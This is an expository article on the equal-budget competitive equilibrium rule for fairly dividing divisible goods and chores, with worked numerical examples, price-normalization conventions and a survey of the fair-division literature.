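# Competitive equilibrium from equal budgets for dividing divisible goods and bads

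## Sharing items by giving everyone the same budget

Competitive equilibrium from equal budgets is a rule for dividing items among people who have equal claims to them. Economists usually call it competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or CEEI. Everyone receives the same amount of play money and faces the same prices, and each person picks the share they like best among those they can afford. The prices are set so that these choices together use up every item exactly. The play money is worthless afterwards and serves only to give everyone the same options.

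The items may be goods, which everyone wants more of, like the furniture in an inheritance, or bads, which everyone wants less of but the group must hand out in full, like housework. An unwanted lamp is not a bad in this sense, because the family can throw it away. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) gives the assets of divorcing partners, office space and shared computing resources as examples of goods, and teaching loads, babysitting and cuts to a company's workforce as examples of bads.

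### Divisible items and linear utility

There are n people, or agents, and one unit of each item. Agent i's share of item a is a number z_ia between 0 and 1. A division lists everyone's shares, and the shares of each item must add up to 1. Half a piano can mean having it for six months of the year, and half a chore can mean doing it every second week.

Few items need to be split. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, under the kind of preferences described next, n agents can reach any outcome that leaves no room for mutual improvement using at most n + m − 1 non-zero shares, where m is the number of items. Each item must go to at least one agent, which uses m of those shares, so at most n − 1 items need to be split, or at most one item when there are two heirs.

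Utility is linear when an agent attaches a fixed value u_ia to a unit of each item and adds up:

U_i = Σ_a u_ia z_ia.

Bads are easier to handle using the positive number d_ia = −u_ia, the disutility of a unit of a, and the total disutility D_i = Σ_a d_ia z_ia. Linearity is a strong assumption because it means that a pair of candlesticks is worth exactly twice as much as one, and that the fourth hour of ironing is no worse than the first.

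Assuming linear utility is practical because an agent can then value ten objects with only ten numbers. Reporting how the objects combine would require valuing 1,023 bundles, even without splitting any object. Fair-division websites depend on this shortcut. On Spliddit, a free site that opened in November 2014, each user divides 1,000 points among the goods. In *Spliddit*, Goldman and Procaccia (2014) give the ease of reporting as a main reason for assuming additive values. The site's first method for goods looked for the strongest of three fairness guarantees that the reports allowed, then maximised the sum of the users' points, rather than using the equal-budget rule. Its developers soon changed the method, and by 2017 Bogomolnaia and colleagues were describing Spliddit as an application of the equal-budget rule.

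People do use such tools, but not all of them have stayed available. The computing magazine XRDS reported in 2017 that Spliddit had attracted 100,000 users in less than two and a half years. The site went down in 2022, and Procaccia has since announced its return, with a much better algorithm for chores. An older tool, Harvey Mudd College's *Fair Division Calculator*, was a Java applet that current browsers cannot run. Another site, Kajibuntan, helps couples divide housework. *fast and fair* (2024) lists it and Spliddit as the two notable exceptions in a field that has stayed mostly theoretical.

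The equal-budget rule depends only on the ratios of each agent's values. Carnegie Mellon University, where Spliddit began, gave the example of someone who would wash the dishes three times to get out of mowing the lawn. That person's disutilities for dishes and lawn could be (1, 3) or (100, 300). Multiplying all of an agent's numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change how the agent ranks shares, and the rule uses only these rankings. So nobody has to decide whether one person's 100 points stand for more happiness than another's. A method that adds up utilities across agents requires this comparison, so a site that maximises the sum must first give everyone the same number of points.

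The running example has two agents and two items.

| | Item a | Item b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the items are goods, the numbers are values, so agent 1 values b twice as much as a, and agent 2 values a twice as much as b. If the items are bads, the same numbers are disutilities, so agent 1 dislikes b twice as much as a.

### How prices and budgets work

We start with the goods and give each agent a budget of 1. Suppose a unit of a costs 1.5 and a unit of b costs 0.5. An agent with linear utility spends only on items that give the most utility per unit of money. Agent 1 gets 1/1.5, or about 0.67, from a and 2/0.5 = 4 from b. Agent 2 gets 2/1.5, or about 1.33, from a and 1/0.5 = 2 from b. Both therefore spend their whole budget on b, and each can buy two units. The price of b is too low for an equilibrium, since the agents demand four units of b when only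 one is available, and nobody buys a.

With bads, the price works as a wage. Each agent must earn 1 by taking on bads, and does so in the least unpleasant way. At the same trial prices, agent 1 suffers about 0.67 per unit of money earned from a and 4 per unit earned from b. For agent 2 the figures are about 1.33 and 2, so both agents choose a. Each needs two thirds of a to earn 1, so together they want four thirds of it when only one unit exists, and b remains undone. The price of b is again too low, but this time because too few agents want b rather than too many.

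A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices together with a division in which no agent would prefer another share that the common budget allows at those prices. The division itself is called a competitive division. A mediator or a website that knows the agents' values can look for the prices and announce the shares without running an actual market.

### Efficiency, envy and fair shares

Two divisions of the goods in the example illustrate the standards economists use to judge a division. In the equal split, each agent takes half of each item and has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. In the lopsided split, agent 1 takes half of b and agent 2 takes the rest, so agent 1 has utility 2 × 0.5 = 1 and agent 2 has utility 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

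A division is efficient if no other division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The equal split is not efficient, because if agent 1 trades 0.1 of a for 0.1 of agent 2's b, each agent gains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The lopsided split is efficient, because agent 1 would want at least two units of a for each unit of b, and agent 2 would give at most half a unit.

A division is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's share to their own. The equal split is envy-free because all agents get the same share. In the lopsided split, agent 1 envies agent 2, because agent 1 values their own share at 1 and agent 2's share at 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

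An agent's fair share is the utility they would get from 1/n of every item, which here is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for both agents. Bogomolnaia and colleagues treat it as a default that each participant could insist on, so a division of goods should give everyone at least this much. Agent 1 gets less than this in the lopsided split.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the agents' utilities. It is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the equal split and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 for the lopsided one, so a higher product doesn't prove that a division is fair, although the division with the highest possible product has a special role when the items are goods. Rescaling one agent's values multiplies the product for every division by the same constant, so it cannot change which division has the highest product. It can, however, change which has the highest sum of utilities. If agent 1 reported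 (100, 200) instead of (1, 2), the sum would be highest when agent 1 got both goods.

For bads, the comparisons are reversed. The fair share of 1.5 becomes an upper limit on disutility, and an agent feels envy when they would find someone else's load lighter than their own. Reversing the Nash product in the same way, by minimizing it, would give all the chores to one person. If agent 1 does both chores, the disutilities are 3 and 0, and their product is 0, the smallest possible value.

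The equal split is envy-free but wasteful, while the lopsided split is efficient but leaves agent 1 envious. Equal budgets guarantee both efficiency and freedom from envy, which *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) gives as a reason for the rule's importance in allocating resources. There is no envy because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's share could have chosen it.

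### Where the rule comes from

The mathematics comes from a model of racetrack betting that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959. Brown and Lin (2012) describe it in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*. Each bettor has a fixed budget and a personal estimate of every horse's chance of winning. The track pools the stakes and pays the pool to those who backed the winner, in proportion to their bets. If π_j is the total staked on horse j and p_ij is bettor i's estimate of its chance of winning, bettor i bets only on the horses with the highest p_ij/π_j. Eisenberg and Gale proved that equilibrium totals exist and are unique.

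This becomes a division of goods if horses are replaced with items and estimates with values. The total staked on a horse becomes the item's price, and bettor i's fraction of that total becomes i's share of the item. Bettors could have different budgets in the original, so equal budgets are a special case. The same work is the source of the theorem that a competitive division of goods maximises the Nash product.

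Economists with no particular interest in linear utility later introduced fairness. According to the *Editors' Note* to one of Hal Varian's later essays, Varian and Duncan Foley first formulated the idea of an envy-free allocation, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin relied on it heavily in 1981 for his account of equality of resources. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian 1974) called a division fair if it was both envy-free and efficient. Varian obtained such divisions by giving everyone an equal part of all the resources and letting them trade at market prices. This works for a very wide class of preferences, but the connection with the Nash product does not hold for all of them. It holds for linear utility and for some other families of preferences in which doubling a share doubles its utility.

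Most of this literature was about goods, but Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin, Fedor Sandomirskiy and Elena Yanovskaya (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, extended the theory to collections that contain both goods and bads, such as the assets and debts of a dissolving partnership. ("Manna" is the field's word for whatever there is to divide.) Their companion work on linear utility, published in 2019 in a version devoted to bads, compared the equal-budget rule with a rival that makes everyone indifferent between their own share and the same fraction of the whole pile. They favored equal budgets for goods but found the choice much harder for bads.

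### Why bads are not goods in reverse

It is tempting to think that bads need no theory of their own. Being spared a chore is pleasant, so one could treat the exemption as a good and divide that instead. Write e_ia = 1 − z_ia for the part of chore a that agent i does not have to do. Then

D_i = Σ_a d_ia − Σ_a d_ia e_ia.

The first sum is constant, so minimizing disutility is the same as maximizing the total value of exemptions, where d_ia is the value of one unit of exemption. The translation is exact up to this point.

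The problem is that no agent can use more than one unit of exemption from a chore, but the agents' shares of the chore add up to 1, so their exemptions must add up to n − 1. Four flatmates with one bathroom to clean must hand out three units of exemption. Three cakes could all go to the flatmate who liked cake best, but the flatmate who most hates cleaning can use only one unit of exemption, so the other two must go to people who mind cleaning less.

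With two agents, n − 1 is 1, so the supply of exemptions looks like that of an ordinary good, but the limit on how much each agent can buy still affects what they choose. At the trial prices of 1.5 and 0.5, the two chores together pay 2 and agent 1 must earn 1, so agent 1 can afford exemptions that cost 1 in total. Exemption from b gives 4 units of relief per unit of money, against 0.67 for a. If b were an ordinary good at that price, agent 1 would spend the whole budget on two units of it. But agent 1 can be excused from b only once, at a cost of 0.5, and has to spend the other 0.5 on exemption from a third of a. That leaves two thirds of a to do, the same load as before. The limit shifts half of the budget to an exemption that gives one sixth as much relief per unit of money, which has no equivalent in a market for goods.

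Bogomolnaia and colleagues attribute the differences they found in how fairly goods and bads can be divided to these capacity limits. For example, under the equal-budget rule, adding another good to an inheritance never leaves any heir worse off. But when three or more agents divide chores, removing a chore can leave someone worse off under any efficient rule that keeps everyone within their fair share.

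## Writing the equilibrium conditions for goods and for bads

Economists define an equilibrium for bads directly, rather than as a market for exemptions from chores, because exemptions have capacity limits that goods lack. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give the two definitions together in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*. A division is competitive if there are prices that meet every condition in the relevant column.

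| | Goods | Bads |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of p_a | What an agent pays for a unit of a | What an agent earns by taking a unit of a |
| Prices | p_a ≥ 0 and Σ_a p_a = n | p_a ≥ 0 and Σ_a p_a = n |
| Agent i's share | Maximizes Σ_a u_ia y_a among bundles with Σ_a p_a y_a ≤ 1 | Minimizes Σ_a d_ia y_a among bundles with Σ_a p_a y_a ≥ 1 |
| Extra rule | None | p_a = 0 if d_ia = 0 for at least one agent |

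Here y_a is the amount of item a in a bundle the agent considers. The prices add up to n because the n agents each spend or earn 1 and together take one unit of each item.

In the running example, prices of 1 and 1 meet the conditions in both columns but support opposite divisions. If the items are goods, agent 1 can spend its budget on a unit of a, which it values at 1, or a unit of b, which it values at 2, so it chooses b. Agent 2 chooses a. If the items are bads, agent 1 can earn 1 by doing a, at a disutility of 1, or b, at a disutility of 2, so it chooses a. Agent 2 chooses b.

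The definitions put no upper limit on y_a, so an agent may consider buying two units of an item when only one exists. The lack of a limit affects the result. Suppose nobody could ask for more than one unit of a good, and let a cost 1.2 and b cost 0.8. Agent 1 would buy all of b and spend the remaining 0.2 on a sixth of a. Agent 2 would spend the whole budget on the other five sixths of a. These choices use up both goods, so these would be equilibrium prices. The same would be true for any price of a between 2/3 and 4/3, as long as the two prices add up to 2, and agent 1's utility could be anything from 1.5 to 2.25. Without the limit, agent 1 wants 1.25 units of b at a price of 0.8, which is more than exists, and the other unequal prices fail in the same way. The only equilibrium prices are therefore 1 for each good, and each agent has a utility of 2.

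### What agents choose

With linear utility, finding the best bundle only takes a comparison of ratios. Suppose all the prices of the goods are positive, and let r_i be the highest of agent i's ratios u_ia/p_a, which measure utility per unit of money. For any bundle that costs at most 1,

Σ_a u_ia y_a = Σ_a (u_ia/p_a) p_a y_a ≤ r_i Σ_a p_a y_a ≤ r_i.

The agent can therefore never get more than r_i, and gets exactly r_i only by spending the whole budget on goods whose ratio is r_i. Equilibrium prices must be positive because an agent who valued a free good would want an unlimited amount of it.

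For bads, let s_i be the lowest of agent i's ratios d_ia/p_a, which measure disutility per unit of pay. If all disutilities and prices are positive, then for any bundle that earns at least 1,

Σ_a d_ia y_a = Σ_a (d_ia/p_a) p_a y_a ≥ s_i Σ_a p_a y_a ≥ s_i.

The agent suffers at least s_i, and suffers exactly s_i by taking only the bads with the lowest ratio and earning exactly 1.

Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, reach the same conclusions for a wider class of preferences, in which doubling a bundle doubles its disutility. An agent who earned more than required could suffer less by shrinking the whole bundle until it earned just enough. A chore that everyone dislikes cannot have a price of zero, because anyone doing it could stop without losing pay. For linear disutility, Kroer and colleagues look for the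 chores with the highest pay per unit of disutility, p_a/d_ia. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* uses the lowest disutility per unit of pay, which selects the same chores.

An agent takes two items only if their ratios are tied. *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019) gives an example in which agents have different earning requirements. Agent 1 must earn 1 and has disutilities of 1 for chore a and 8 for chore b. Agent 2 must earn 2 and has disutilities of 1 for a and 2 for b. In one of the equilibria, a pays 1/3 and b pays 8/3.

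| | Disutility per unit of pay, a | Disutility per unit of pay, b | Share | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 3 | All of a, 1/4 of b | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 3/4 of b | 2 |

Agent 1 would be just as content with three units of a and none of b, or with three eighths of b and none of a, because all three bundles earn 1 and have a disutility of 3. When there is a tie like this, the prices alone do not determine agent 1's share. The shares of each chore must also add up to 1, and only one combination here meets that condition.

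### Negative prices and a budget of −1

The table above describes bads with positive numbers, as if they were paid work. An alternative is to give each bad a negative price and each agent a negative budget. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities*, use this convention to cover goods and bads with a single definition. Every agent has the same budget β and maximizes utility among bundles that satisfy

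Σ_a p_a y_a ≤ β.

For goods, β is 1 and the prices are positive. For bads, β is −1 and the prices are negative, so each agent starts with a debt of 1 that it must clear by taking on bads. Multiplying the constraint by −1 gives Σ_a |p_a| y_a ≥ 1, the earning requirement in the table. Maximizing a negative utility is the same as minimizing disutility. The two conventions therefore give the same divisions, and converting between them only means changing the signs of the prices and the budget. In the example from Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, who use negative numbers throughout, the prices are −1/3 and −8/3 and the budgets are −1 and −2.

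Negative prices are most useful when a collection contains both goods and bads, or items that some agents like and others dislike, because a single budget can then cover items with prices of either sign. If every item is a bad, positive payments are easier to read because a higher number means better pay. Both 2026 papers on chores use positive payments.

The ratio test still needs two versions when prices are negative. A bad has negative utility and a negative price, so its ratio of utility to price is positive, like a good's, but agents choose the goods with the highest ratio and the bads with the lowest. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore state the test for bads separately, using the absolute values |u_ia| and |p_a|.

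Negative budgets are also easy to misread. An agent with a budget of −2 is entitled to twice as much work as an agent with −1, as Brânzei and Sandomirskiy explain in their two-chore example. In their introduction, they correctly give a full-time worker a budget of −1 and a half-time worker −0.5, which gives the second worker half the duty. But in their description of the model, they give the half-time worker a budget of −2, which would mean twice the duty.

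### Bads that someone does not mind

The extra rule for bads sets the price of every harmless bad to zero. A harmless bad is one that at least one agent doesn't mind taking, even if everyone else hates it. Under this rule, nobody earns anything by taking it. Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate the need for the rule with these disutilities:

| | Bad a | Bad b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 |

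Without the rule, there are three solutions. To find them, let p be the payment for a and 2 − p the payment for b. If p is positive, agent 2 can earn any amount from a without suffering, so agent 2 takes only a and leaves all of b to agent 1. There is only one unit of a, and agent 2 must earn at least 1 from it, so p must be at least 1.

If p is 1, agent 1 earns 1 from b and each agent takes one bad. If p is higher, b pays less than 1, and agent 1 has to make up the difference by taking some of a. Agent 1 will take both only if they are equally unpleasant per unit of pay, which means 2/p = 1/(2 − p), or p = 4/3. The remaining possibility is p = 0, in which case b pays 2, each agent earns 1 by taking half of it, and agent 2 takes a for no pay.

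| Pay for a and b | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Disutilities of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 and 2/3 | 1/4 of a, all of b | 3/4 of a | 1.5 and 0 |
| 1 and 1 | All of b | All of a | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 1/2 of b | All of a, 1/2 of b | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first solution is inefficient because agent 2 could take the last quarter of a without any disutility, which would reduce agent 1's disutility by 0.5. But agent 2 has already earned the required 1 and has no reason to take more. In the second solution, agent 2 earns 1 for a bad that causes agent 2 no disutility. The zero-price rule eliminates both solutions and leaves only the third, in which the agents split b equally.

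It is debatable whether this is fair to agent 2, who takes all of the bad that agent 1 dislikes more and half of the other. Agent 1 gets all the benefit of agent 2's tolerance. Compared with an equal split of everything, which gives each agent their fair share, agent 1's disutility falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while agent 2's stays at 0.5, half of 0 + 1.

Equilibrium pay doesn't normally depend on how much someone suffers. In the running example, agent 2 earns 1 by taking b, even though agent 2 minds b only half as much as agent 1 does. This counts against reading the budget as a duty to carry part of the burden, which agent 2 wouldn't meet by taking a because a is no burden to agent 2.

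Bogomolnaia and colleagues justify the rule by saying that it eliminates inefficient solutions like the first one. They acknowledge that it also discards the second solution, which is efficient. That solution is envy-free too, since agent 1 suffers 1 from their own share and would suffer 2 from agent 2's. Efficiency can't justify the whole rule, because requiring the division to be efficient would eliminate the first solution and keep the other two.

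The definition in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, by Bogomolnaia and colleagues, also supports the zero-price rule. It requires agents to be parsimonious, so an agent with several equally good bundles must choose the cheapest. If a harmless bad has a negative price, an agent who doesn't mind it can keep adding units without losing utility, and each unit makes the bundle cheaper, so there is no cheapest bundle. If the price is positive, an agent has to pay to take the bad, so nobody takes it. The price must therefore be zero. When all the items are bads, the zero-price rule and parsimony exclude the same solutions.

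The rule also makes the outcome change abruptly when an agent goes from not minding a bad to minding it slightly. If agent 2's disutility for a were 0.01 instead of 0, the rule would no longer apply to a, because a would not be harmless. The first two rows of the table would then describe competitive divisions, with agent 2 taking none of b. Both would be efficient, because agent 2 could no longer take more of a without suffering a little. In the only other equilibrium, the payment for a would be about 0.02 and agent 2 would take 0.495 of b, slightly less than half. An agent who doesn't mind a therefore loses nothing by reporting a slight dislike, and may avoid b altogether.

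Brânzei and Sandomirskiy point out that any bad to which some agent is indifferent can go to that agent at a price of zero without affecting anyone's utility. The equal-budget rule then has to divide only the bads that everyone minds. In the example, agent 2 takes bad a, which leaves only bad b to divide.

### Cases the definitions exclude

Bogomolnaia and colleagues leave out a few kinds of problem because the answers are obvious. If an item makes no difference to anyone, it doesn't matter who gets it. If an agent values none of the goods, the others can divide everything among themselves.

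*Competitive division of a mixed manna* shows that leaving an indifferent agent in a division of goods can cause waste. In its example, agent 1 values *a* at 6 and *b* at 2, while agent 2 is indifferent to *a* and dislikes *b*. At prices of 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, agent 1 gets 4 units of utility per unit of money from either item and can afford all of *b* and a third of *a*. Agent 2 can spend the whole budget on the other two thirds of *a*. Neither agent can do better within the budget, but agent 2's share of *a* is wasted.

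Parsimony prevents this by requiring agent 2 to spend nothing. Agent 1 then buys everything at prices of 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b, where either item gives 8 units of utility per unit of money. Bogomolnaia and colleagues print both prices as 0.5, but agent 1 would then want two units of a and none of b. Either way, the prices add up to 1 instead of 2 because only one agent spends money. If they had to add up to 2, agent 1 couldn't afford everything and agent 2 would have to buy something. The simpler definition for goods, which has the price-sum condition but no parsimony requirement, therefore requires every agent to value at least one good.

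If every bad is harmless to at least one agent, the bads can be divided so that everyone has a disutility of zero. A single agent who minds nothing can take everything, or, if one flatmate doesn't mind cooking and another doesn't mind cleaning, each can take the chore they don't mind. The efficient divisions are then exactly those in which nobody suffers. The definition for bads can't be satisfied in this case, because the zero-price rule would set every price to zero, so nobody could earn 1 and the prices couldn't add up to n.

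With these cases excluded, every agent has a positive utility in a competitive division of goods and a positive disutility in a competitive division of bads. With goods, each agent values at least one item, and no price can be higher than n, so a budget of 1 buys at least 1/n of that item. With bads, each agent has to earn 1 from bads that have a positive price, and under the zero-price rule every agent has a positive disutility for those bads. Both 2026 papers on chores avoid the special cases by assuming that every agent has a positive disutility for every chore, so there are no harmless bads and the definition for bads needs no extra rule.

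## Fixing the scale of prices

Prices and budgets are in play money, which has no value of its own. If we multiply every price and every budget by the same positive number λ, an agent dividing goods can afford a bundle y when Σ_a λp_a y_a ≤ λ, whereas before the condition was Σ_a p_a y_a ≤ 1. These inequalities are equivalent, so the agent has the same affordable bundles and the same favourites. The argument for bads is identical, with ≥ in place of ≤. Kroer and colleagues state that, for chores, scaling prices and earning requirements together leaves the equilibrium divisions unchanged.

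In the running example, prices of 100 and budgets of 100 therefore give the same division as prices of 1 and budgets of 1. Every agent's budget has to be multiplied by the same factor, because multiplying only agent 1's budget by 100 would make agent 1 richer than the others. Utilities can be rescaled for one agent alone without changing the division.

Multiplying all prices and budgets by a common factor doesn't change the equilibrium allocation, so one convention is enough to fix the scale. Setting every budget to 1 does this, which makes also requiring the prices to add up to n seem unnecessary.

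### Why the prices add up to n

If every agent spends or earns exactly 1, then

n = Σ_i Σ_a p_a z_ia = Σ_a p_a Σ_i z_ia = Σ_a p_a.

The first step adds up the agents' spending or earnings, the second groups the same money by item, and the third uses the fact that the shares of each item add up to 1.

When each agent has a budget of 1, equilibrium prices must add up to the number of agents. Suppose there are two agents and the prices add up to 3. If the items are goods, buying all of them costs 3, but the agents have only 2 between them, so they can't buy everything, whatever their values. If the items are bads that both agents dislike, taking all of them pays 3, so at least one agent earns 1.5 or more. That agent needs to earn only 1, so it could take a smaller share and suffer less. In the running example with both prices at 1.5, each agent takes two thirds of one item, and a third of each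 item is left over.

Prices that sum to 1 are too low. The two agents can buy all the goods and still have 1 left between them, and whoever has money left will want more goods. If the items are bads, doing all the work pays 1, but the agents need to earn 2 between them.

### When the condition follows from the others

This calculation depends on everyone spending or earning exactly 1. The price-sum condition is therefore redundant if the other conditions already guarantee that.

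For goods, the other conditions in the definition guarantee the price-sum condition if each agent values at least one good, because each agent's best share then uses up the whole budget. Removing it from the definition for goods therefore allows no new divisions.

For bads, the guarantee depends on the rule that harmless bads have a price of zero. Under that rule, everyone dislikes every bad that pays, so nobody earns more than 1. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* and Kroer and colleagues use models without harmless bads. They leave the price sum out of their definitions and derive it from the other conditions.

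Without the zero-price rule, the guarantee fails. Suppose again that agent 1 has disutilities of 2 for a and 1 for b, and agent 2 has disutilities of 0 and 1. Let a pay 3/2 and b pay 1. Agent 1 suffers 4/3 per unit of pay from a and 1 from b, so agent 1 does b and earns 1. Agent 2 does all of a without suffering and earns 3/2, which is more than agent 2 needs, but doing less would bring no gain. Both agents have a best share, all the work gets done, and the prices add up to 5/2.

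Many other prices work too:

| Pay for a and b | Price sum | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Agent 2's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 and 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 of a, all of b | 3/4 of a | 1 |
| 1.6 and 0.8 | 2.4 | 1/8 of a, all of b | 7/8 of a | 1.4 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | All of b | All of a | 2 |
| 3/2 and 1 | 5/2 | All of b | All of a | 3/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | All of b | All of a | 1 |

Here the price-sum condition excludes the wrong division. It rules out the second row, where agent 1 does an eighth of a, and keeps the first, where agent 1 does a quarter of a and agent 2 is no better off. The condition therefore cannot replace the zero-price rule, which rules out all five rows.

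*Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) instead defines equilibrium so that each agent earns exactly the required amount, which fixes the sum of prices even if some bads are harmless. At prices of 3/2 and 1, agent 2 earns too much, so the definition isn't met. The first and last rows still satisfy it, so it does no more than the price-sum condition.

Computed equilibria are often approximate, and their prices then sum only approximately to n. In their approximate definition, Chaudhury and colleagues let each agent's earnings be anywhere from 1 − ε to 1/(1 − ε) times the requirement, and the total amount done of each chore vary by the same factors. The two errors can compound, so the prices may add up to anything from (1 − ε)²n to n/(1 − ε)². For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the sum can range from 98.01 to about 102.03.

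A condition that follows from the others can still be useful because it limits the search to a bounded set of prices. Some existence proofs for bads limit the search in this way, as does the algorithm by Chaudhury and colleagues.

### Other ways to set the scale

Authors use several conventions for scaling prices, so prices from one paper can look wrong by the standards of another. The example with disutilities of (2, 1) and (0.01, 1) has three equilibria, which makes it useful for comparing the conventions. Each cell gives the prices of a and b.

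| Convention | Agent 1 does b and a quarter of a | Agent 1 does b, agent 2 does a | Agent 2 does a and 0.495 of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets are 1, prices add up to 2 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 | 0.02 and 1.98 |
| Budgets are 1/2, prices add up to 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| Price of a is 1 | 1 and 0.5 (budgets 0.75) | 1 and 1 (budgets 1) | 1 and 100 (budgets 50.5) |

If the prices add up to 1, each price is the item's fraction of the total value, and each agent's budget is 1/n. The drawback is that every budget changes when someone joins the group. The usual mistake is to combine prices from this convention with budgets of 1. At prices of 0.5 and 0.5, an agent who had to earn 1 would have to do two units of chores.

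Setting one item's price to 1 is common elsewhere in economics, where that item is called the numéraire. Here, however, the budget is unknown until the equilibrium has been found. In the last row of the table, the budget is 0.75, 1 or 50.5, depending on the equilibrium. If agent 2's disutility for a is δ instead of 0.01, the last of these budgets becomes (1 + 1/δ)/2, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. If δ is zero, a is harmless to agent 2 and its price must be zero, so no rescaling can make it 1. The method always works if the chosen item is a good that someone values or a bad that everyone dislikes, because its equilibrium price is then positive.

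A different approach is to set each budget equal to the value of 1/n of every item:

β = (1/n) Σ_a p_a.

Varian's procedure of trading from an equal split gives everyone a budget exactly equal to what that split costs or earns. Every agent could therefore choose the equal split, so nobody ends up worse off than with their fair share.

This formula doesn't fix the scale, though. Doubling the prices doubles the budgets, and adding up the budgets gives Σ_a p_a = n × (1/n) Σ_a p_a, which is true at any prices. The price-sum condition doesn't follow from the other conditions in this case, but imposing it costs nothing. Any equilibrium with a positive price sum can be rescaled until the prices add up to n, at which point the budgets are 1. (When a collection mixes goods and bads, the sum can also be zero or negative.)

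### Unequal supplies, unequal budgets and separate groups

Suppose there are S_a units of item a and agent i has a budget of B_i. Adding up the money as before gives

Σ_a S_a p_a = Σ_i B_i.

*Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* calls this identity payment balance. For example, three flatmates have to wash the dishes 14 times a week and mow the lawn once. Two must each earn 1, and the third, who is often away, must earn 1/2. Equilibrium prices then satisfy 14 p_dishes + p_lawn = 2.5. The sum of the two prices would have no particular meaning without weighting them by the amount of work.

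Dividing the work into more or fewer items doesn't change the total. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia and colleagues merge two items into one by giving the new item a price of p_k ω_k + p_{k+1} ω_{k+1}, where p is the price and ω the supply of each original item, and keeping all other prices the same. The total is therefore 2.5 whether a week's dishes count as one item or as 14.

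The same balance holds within smaller groups. An agent and a chore are linked if the agent earns money from the chore, and a group consists of all agents and chores connected by a chain of links. The agents in a group earn only from its chores, and nobody else does those chores. Kroer and colleagues use this to recover actual prices from price ratios. In Brânzei and Sandomirskiy's example, agent 1 does both chores and has disutility 1 for a and 8 for b, so b must pay eight times as much as a. The two agents and two chores form a single group with a total requirement of 3, so 9p_a = 3, which gives prices of 1/3 for a and 8/3 for b.

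In the running example with bads, each agent does one chore, so there are two groups and each chore must pay 1. Prices of 1.5 and 0.5 have the correct total of 2, but one agent would earn too much and the other too little.

Balance within groups is harder to achieve when an agent's requirement depends on prices. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (2020) studies a model in which agents start with amounts of various chores and must earn what those chores are worth. The prices add up to 1, but they must also balance within each group of agents and the chores those agents can do. Suppose that two agents each start with half of each of two chores, a and b, but agent 1 can do only a and agent 2 only b. Agent 1 must earn (p_a + p_b)/2 and can earn only p_a, so the two prices must be equal. Balance here determines the ratio of the prices, not just their scale. The paper has to prove that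 prices meeting all these requirements exist before looking for an equilibrium among them.

### Limits on what a bad can pay

So far, prices could always be high enough for everyone to earn 1, because nobody has to supply the play money that the chores pay. This is not always possible if there is a limit on the total amount that agents can earn from each chore.

Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2024), in *Constant-Factor EFX Exists for Chores*, introduced such limits to help assign chores that can't be split. (EFX, or envy-freeness up to any item, means that an agent would stop envying others after dropping any one of their own chores.) They give an example with three agents, each of whom must earn 1, and four chores:

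| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium pay, no limits | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Agents 1 and 2 each do half of chore 1, and agent 3 does everything else. If nobody can split chore 1, turning these shares into whole chores leaves agent 1 or agent 2 with nothing to do, and agent 3 envies that agent.

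Now suppose that no chore can pay out more than 1 in total. One equilibrium has prices of 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Agent 1 earns 1 by doing half of chore 1, which reaches that chore's limit. Agent 2 does chore 2 and half of chore 3, and agent 3 does the rest of chore 3 and chore 4. The agents earn 3 in total, but the prices add up to 4 because half of chore 1 remains undone. The price of chore 1 could be anything from 4/3 to 8/3 without affecting the other prices or anyone's earnings, so the sum of the prices isn't fixed.

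The quantity that does add up to n is the amount each chore actually pays out. If c_a is the limit for chore a, the payout is

q_a = min(p_a, c_a), and Σ_a q_a = n.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (Murhekar, 2026) gives an example in which the old condition, that prices add up to n, excludes every equilibrium. One agent has disutilities of 1 and 4 for two chores, must earn 1, and can earn at most 1/2 from each chore. The agent must therefore earn 1/2 from each, so the two chores must be equally attractive, which requires the second price to be four times the first. The first price is at least 1/2, so the second is at least 2, and the prices add up to at least 5/2, which is more than n = 1.

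Murhekar therefore works with payouts instead of prices. In his definition of an approximate equilibrium, individual earnings can be slightly too high or too low, but the total must be exactly n.

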